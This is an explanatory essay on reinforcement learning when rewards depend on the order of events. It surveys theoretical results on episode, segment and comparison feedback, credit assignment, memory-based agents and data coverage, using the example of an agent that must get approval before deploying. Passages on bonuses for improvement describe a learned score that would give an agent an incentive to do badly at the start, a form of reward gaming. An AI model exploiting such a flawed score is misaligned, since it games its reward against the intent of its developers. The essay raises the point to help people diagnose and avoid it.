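| One reward per stage | 10 | 20 |
| One weight per pair, for which stage comes first | 45 | 190 |
| One reward per stage and position | 100 | 400 |
| A separate score for every order | 3,628,800 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Without discounting, the first kind gives every order the same total. The last can represent any preference among the orders. (Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so a developer can set one of the 3,628,800 to zero.)

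Suppose labellers make 10,000 comparisons between randomly chosen orders. These involve at most 20,000 orders, or 0.6% of the total, and a model with a separate score for every order learns nothing about the rest. With pair weights, each comparison gives information about many orders. Two random orders disagree about any given pair of stages half the time, so each of the 45 weights affects about 5,000 of the comparisons.

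A standard result in learning theory shows how much the restriction matters. If one of N candidate rules is correct and the labels contain no errors, then

$$\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labelled examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. Suppose people label random orders as acceptable or not, and we set both ε and δ to 0.05. If the rule is a single prerequisite, there are 90 candidates, and 150 labels are enough. If it can be any set of prerequisites, there are at most 3⁴⁵ candidates, because each pair has a required order or none, and about 1,050 labels are enough. If any set of orders could be the acceptable one, the formula gives about 50 million labels, which is more than it would take to label every order once.

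A restriction helps only if the true preference satisfies it. No set of pair weights can fit the preference of the cook with one pan, however many comparisons the cook supplies. Neural networks have no explicit list of candidates. Their architecture and training determine which orders they treat alike, and a developer may have to test a network to learn which orders those are.

A score that is easy to learn can still be hard to optimise. Finding the order with the highest total pair weight is the linear ordering problem, which is NP-hard in general. A program can solve it for ten stages by working through their 1,024 subsets, but 40 stages have about 1.1 trillion subsets. The problem is easy if the weights only represent consistent prerequisites, because at each step the agent can choose any stage whose prerequisites are complete.

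### Learning from one score per episode

An episode is one complete run of a task. Theorists usually measure learning by regret, an agent's total shortfall from the best policy over all its episodes. If regret grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an agent that sees only the sum of its rewards at the end of each episode. The agent estimates the individual rewards by least squares, choosing values whose totals are as close as possible to the observed sums. For example, if two approvals and one deployment total 4, and one approval and two deployments total 5, then an approval must be worth 1 and a deployment 2.

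With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each, one bound on regret in an unfamiliar environment is S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound assumes a hidden sum of per-state rewards, and the regression uses only the number of visits to each state and action, so the result covers order-dependent rewards only if the state records the order.

Adding the approval to the deploying agent's state solves this but doubles the number of states, S. The regret bound then quadruples, and the agent may need 16 times as many episodes for the same guarantee. The computing time per episode includes a term proportional to (SA)³, which grows eightfold. If the state must record which of ten stages are complete, that term grows about a billionfold. These are upper bounds for a general-purpose method, so the actual requirements could be much lower.

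*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that feedback reflects a hidden sum of per-step rewards. The agent gets one label per episode, success or failure. The probability of success is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features of the whole trajectory, and the agent knows the features but not the weights. The features can be ordered-pair counts, so the result covers feedback that depends on order. Regret again grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

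The difficulty is computation, because before each episode the agent must find the best policy among all those that can use the full history. Chatterji and colleagues give no efficient way to do this in general. Their efficient version requires features that add up over steps and assumes that the agent can explore all of them. Its regret grows as the two-thirds power of the number of episodes, so halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes. The features can depend on the step number, so they can represent when an event happened, but they can't represent whether one event came before another unless the state keeps a record of earlier stages.

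A developer could also ask for feedback more often. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each episode into m equal segments and again assume a hidden sum. If the agent receives the total reward for each segment, more segments help little. If it receives a thumbs up or down, they help a great deal, because the regret bound contains the factor

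$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. With 100 steps and a largest reward of 0.1, this factor is about 148 for one segment and 2.7 for five. Long segments can have such high or low totals that nearly all labels are the same, so the labels reveal little about individual actions.

Preferences about order complicate this advice, because shorter segments are more likely to separate an approval from its deployment.

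### When totals are as good as step rewards

Process supervision, which labels every step, takes more labelling than outcome supervision, which labels only the complete result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two in mathematics, training reward models on 1 to 200 solutions per problem and using them to choose the best of 500. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. However, the comparison measured data in solutions rather than labels, and process supervision needs several labels per solution.

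Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that any such gap probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes. They consider a fixed dataset of n trajectories with total scores, and fit per-step rewards to the totals. For any new policy, the error in its predicted average return is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

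Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the data cover the new policy, as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a given state and step to how often the data do. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of supervision may still differ by powers of H. The bound on the number of trajectories contains H³, which is 8,000 for 20 steps, so the theory allows a large practical gap.

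The result has to assume that a run's total score is the sum of hidden, separate rewards for each action, as a small example shows. Suppose approval followed by deployment scores 1, approval followed by waiting scores 0, and waiting twice scores 0. Under this assumption, waiting and then deploying must score 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Totals are so informative because they can determine the score of a run that isn't in the data. But if the true score of that unapproved deployment is −10, the inference is badly wrong.

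Recording history in the state makes the sum valid again, but coverage can get much worse. Suppose the data come from an agent that chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. C is 2 if the state is only the step number, but it rises to 2²⁰, or about a million, if the state contains the full history, because only about one run in a million takes the first action at every step. Jia and colleagues note that the same happens when a language model's state is all the text so far.

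A small memory can avoid most of this increase. If the state records only whether the first action has happened yet, C is 4. But C is still about a million for a policy that never takes the first action, because long runs without that action are very rare in the data.

Jia and colleagues extend the theorem to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The bound then gains a factor of V exp(2V), where V is the largest possible return, because labels become nearly certain when two scores are far apart. If an approved deployment scores 1 and an unapproved one scores −10, labellers would choose the unapproved run about once in 60,000 comparisons under this model. If the unapproved run scored −20, they would choose it about once in 1.3 billion. A few thousand comparisons would probably include no such choices in either case, so they can't establish how large the penalty is. The agent's reward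 model needs the size of the penalty to determine how much risk of an unapproved deployment the agent should accept.

### Dividing a final score among the steps

An agent that receives a score only at the end of a run has to work out which actions were responsible, which is the credit assignment problem. A policy gradient method can learn without dividing the score among the actions. It makes every action in a high-scoring run more likely and every action in a low-scoring run less likely, and the effects on irrelevant actions average out over many runs. This works for any trajectory score, including order-sensitive ones. But Efroni and colleagues warn that when exploration is hard, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with their length. For example, if only one of the 2²⁰ sequences of 20 binary choices succeeds, a random agent needs about a million runs on average to see a success.

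Dividing the score can speed up learning, depending on how it is divided. Suppose the deploying agent is equally likely to request approval and then deploy, or to deploy and then request approval. Its final score is 1 if it requests approval first and −10 if it deploys first.

| Method | Approval first: approval, deployment | Deployment first: deployment, approval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the last step | 0, 1 | 0, −10 |
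| Equal shares | 0.5, 0.5 | −5, −5 |
| Advantage | 5.5, 0 | −5.5, 0 |

The advantage of an action is the expected final score after taking it minus the expected score before choosing. The expected score at the start is −4.5, so requesting approval has an advantage of 5.5 and deploying has an advantage of −5.5. The second action has an advantage of zero because the outcome is already certain. Only this method assigns the credit and blame to the first action, which determined the outcome.

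Every method gives the approved run a total 11 points higher than the other run's. This difference disappears if a model then learns one fixed reward per event. Averaging the equal shares gives approval and deployment −2.25 each, and averaging the advantages gives approval 2.75 and deployment −2.75. Either way, both orders have the same total. The division preserves order only if an event's reward can depend on whether the change already has approval.

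Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Some developers instead use the expected final score as the step reward, which can favour a worse policy. For example, once an agent has approval, requesting it again keeps the expected score at 1, so the agent would earn a point for each extra request even though the advantage of that request is 0.

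Estimating advantages takes additional runs from intermediate points, and a long trajectory has many of them. The final scores in this example have a standard deviation of 5.5, so estimating the starting value alone with a standard error of 0.5 takes 121 runs.

### Learning to act when order counts

Even with a correct reward, the agent has to learn a policy that uses the history. Relearning the environment's behaviour for each memory state wastes data, because an approval doesn't change how the screen responds to a click. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) presents QR-Max, an algorithm that learns the environment's behaviour once and reuses it for every memory state.

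QR-Max saves more observations as the memory grows. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and 4 actions, and the agent must try each action 39 times in each state, the threshold Trapasso and colleagues used. With a two-state memory, learning separately for every combination of environment state and memory state takes up to 312,000 observations, and QR-Max takes up to 158,000. With 1,024 memory states, the figures are about 160 million and 1.2 million.

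In tests on three grid maps, R-Max, which learns every combination separately, needed 3 to 11 times as many steps as QR-Max. On one map, R-Max took 272,080 steps and QR-Max took 24,222. QR-Max also guarantees that the number of clearly suboptimal steps grows only polynomially. But the agent must see the memory state and receive rewards at every step, so the result doesn't cover learning the reward from people's judgements.

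In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) let the agent learn its own memory. At each step the agent updates a small internal state and then acts on it, and training adjusts both how it updates the state and how it chooses actions to increase the reward. Rewards may depend on the whole history, so the method covers a single order-sensitive score at the end. The leading term in the bound on the average squared size of the gradient is proportional to H^{3.5}/√K, where H is the episode length and K is the number of episodes. Doubling the episode length can therefore require 128 times as many episodes for the same bound.

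A small gradient means only that small changes to the policy no longer help much. An agent that almost never deploys can also have a small gradient, because it rarely receives the reward for an approved deployment. On five test tasks, the method compared favourably with agents whose memory learned to predict future observations.

The table shows which results cover order:

| Work | Feedback | Guarantee | Covers order? |
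|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | total per episode | regret of √K | only through the state |
| Chatterji and colleagues, general | success label per episode | regret of √K | yes, but planning may be intractable |
| Chatterji and colleagues, efficient | success label per episode | regret of K^{2/3} | through the state or step number |
| Du and colleagues | label per segment | regret of √K | only through the state |
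| Jia and colleagues | totals or comparisons | error of 1/√n | only through the state |
| Trapasso and colleagues | reward and memory state at each step | polynomially many poor steps | yes, if the agent sees the memory state |
| Kar and colleagues | history-dependent rewards | squared gradient of 1/√K | yes, but it may settle on a poor policy |

*Open Problem*, a 2025 abstract from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, says there are still no efficient algorithms with provable regret bounds for non-Markovian rewards, even when the agent knows how the environment works. Its claim that no principled approaches exist seems too strong, since Chatterji and colleagues have a regret bound and reward machines support efficient planning. Combining a general reward, efficient computation and a good bound remains an open problem.

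### Orders missing from the data

More data helps only if it includes orders of events that the candidate models score differently. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves that if two models predict the same observations for every history a policy can produce, data from that policy never change the odds between them. Suppose one model gives 1 point for deployment only after approval, and another gives 1 point for any deployment. If the agent that produced the data always got approval before deploying, even a million runs would not change the odds between the two models.

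Data that visit every memory state can also be insufficient. The deploying agent starts every run without approval, so the data cover that state well, but they never include a deployment from it. Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that checks for this problem by following both models' memories together and searching for an action on which their predictions differ. Its running time grows linearly with the number of combinations of memory states. It agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried.

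They also checked whether data from the given policies satisfied an assumption behind earlier guarantees for learning from recorded data. The assumption failed in three of their four test environments, and each time, adding the experiment their algorithm identified made it hold. For the deploying agent, the missing experiment is an unapproved deployment, which a developer could stage in a sandbox. However, the algorithm needs two fully specified models, and a developer may not think of the right alternative model.

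Demonstrations raise the opposite problem, because an order that doesn't matter can look like a rule. Suppose ten stages can come in any order and each demonstrator picks an order at random. With five demonstrations, each pair of stages has a 1/16 chance of appearing in the same order every time, so on average about 2.8 of the 45 pairs will look like prerequisites. With ten demonstrations, the average drops to 0.09.

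Shared habits don't average out in this way. If everyone puts down the plate before the fork, a thousand demonstrations contain no counterexample, and held-out demonstrations from the same people won't reveal that the order is optional. The reward model may then penalise valid alternatives, as can happen with RoboLongR's training. A more reliable check is to swap two neighbouring stages, which changes the order of only that pair, and ask people whether the result is worse. If they say no, the developer can train the model to give both versions the same score.

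### Rewarding a bad start

Suppose a developer wants to favour improvement and adds w times the fitted slope to the sum of the stage values. Compare two paths:

- (0, 5, 5, 5, 5) has a sum of 20 and a slope of 1, so it scores 20 + w.
- (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) has a sum of 25 and a slope of 0, so it scores 25.

If w is above 5, the first path scores higher, although it is worse at the first stage and no better at any other. An agent trained on this score would have an incentive to do badly at first. In Loewenstein and Prelec's model of people's preferences, the same thing happens when β + σ exceeds 0.5, so a strong enough dislike of uneven sequences prevents it.

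For a path with n stages, lowering the first by 1 point raises the fitted slope by 6/(n(n + 1)). A bad start therefore pays whenever

$$w>\frac{n(n+1)}{6}$$

This threshold is 5 for five stages and about 18 for ten. The later stages in the first half have higher thresholds, and improving a stage in the second half never lowers the slope. If w stays below the threshold, improving any stage therefore never lowers the score.

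This limit still allows a substantial preference about order. The slopes of the rising and falling paths differ by 1.6, so a weight of 1.375 produces the score difference of 2.2 that matches a nine-to-one preference. A bonus for improvement therefore doesn't have to reward a bad start, but a model that learns the weight from comparisons could still learn a weight that does.

Other scores have similar flaws. If a score subtracts the largest fall from the total with a weight above 1, (5, 9, 5, 5, 5) scores lower than five fives, so an agent would avoid a temporary success. A developer can test any learned score by raising one stage at a time and checking that the score doesn't drop. The test makes sense only when the change to that stage is an improvement in context. For example, deploying sooner is no improvement if approval is still missing.

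### When the learner prefers peaks by itself

An agent can also appear to prefer certain trajectory shapes even when its reward is a plain discounted sum. Reinforcement learning agents often estimate a state's value, which is the return they expect from that state, and errors in these estimates can favour one pattern of rewards over another.

*Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two ten-step paths from the same starting point. The steady path gives 2 points at every step. The peak path gives 10 points at the third step, 6 at the last and none at the others. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peak path 12.81.

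Veselý and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate these values with a method based on eligibility traces, which pass prediction errors back to earlier states. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how far the errors travel. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network rated the peak path higher. They explain that a large reward causes a large error, which changes weights that the network also uses for other states. The bias vanished when they replaced ordinary gradient descent with RMSprop, which scales down updates when recent gradients have been large.

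They link this bias to the peak-end rule in human memory and suggest that people may show it for a similar reason. One artificial task and a network with 16 hidden units are weak evidence for that. The experiment also doesn't test reordering, because the two paths contain different rewards and the peak stays at the third step. Their training method gives less weight to errors at later steps when λ is below 1, so moving the peak might change the bias, but they didn't test this.

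The result still helps diagnose an agent's behaviour. If an agent prefers an early peak to a steady run, the developer can calculate both returns from the reward model. If the steady run has the higher return, the fault is in the value estimates or the policy, and changing how the reward model treats order would not correct it.
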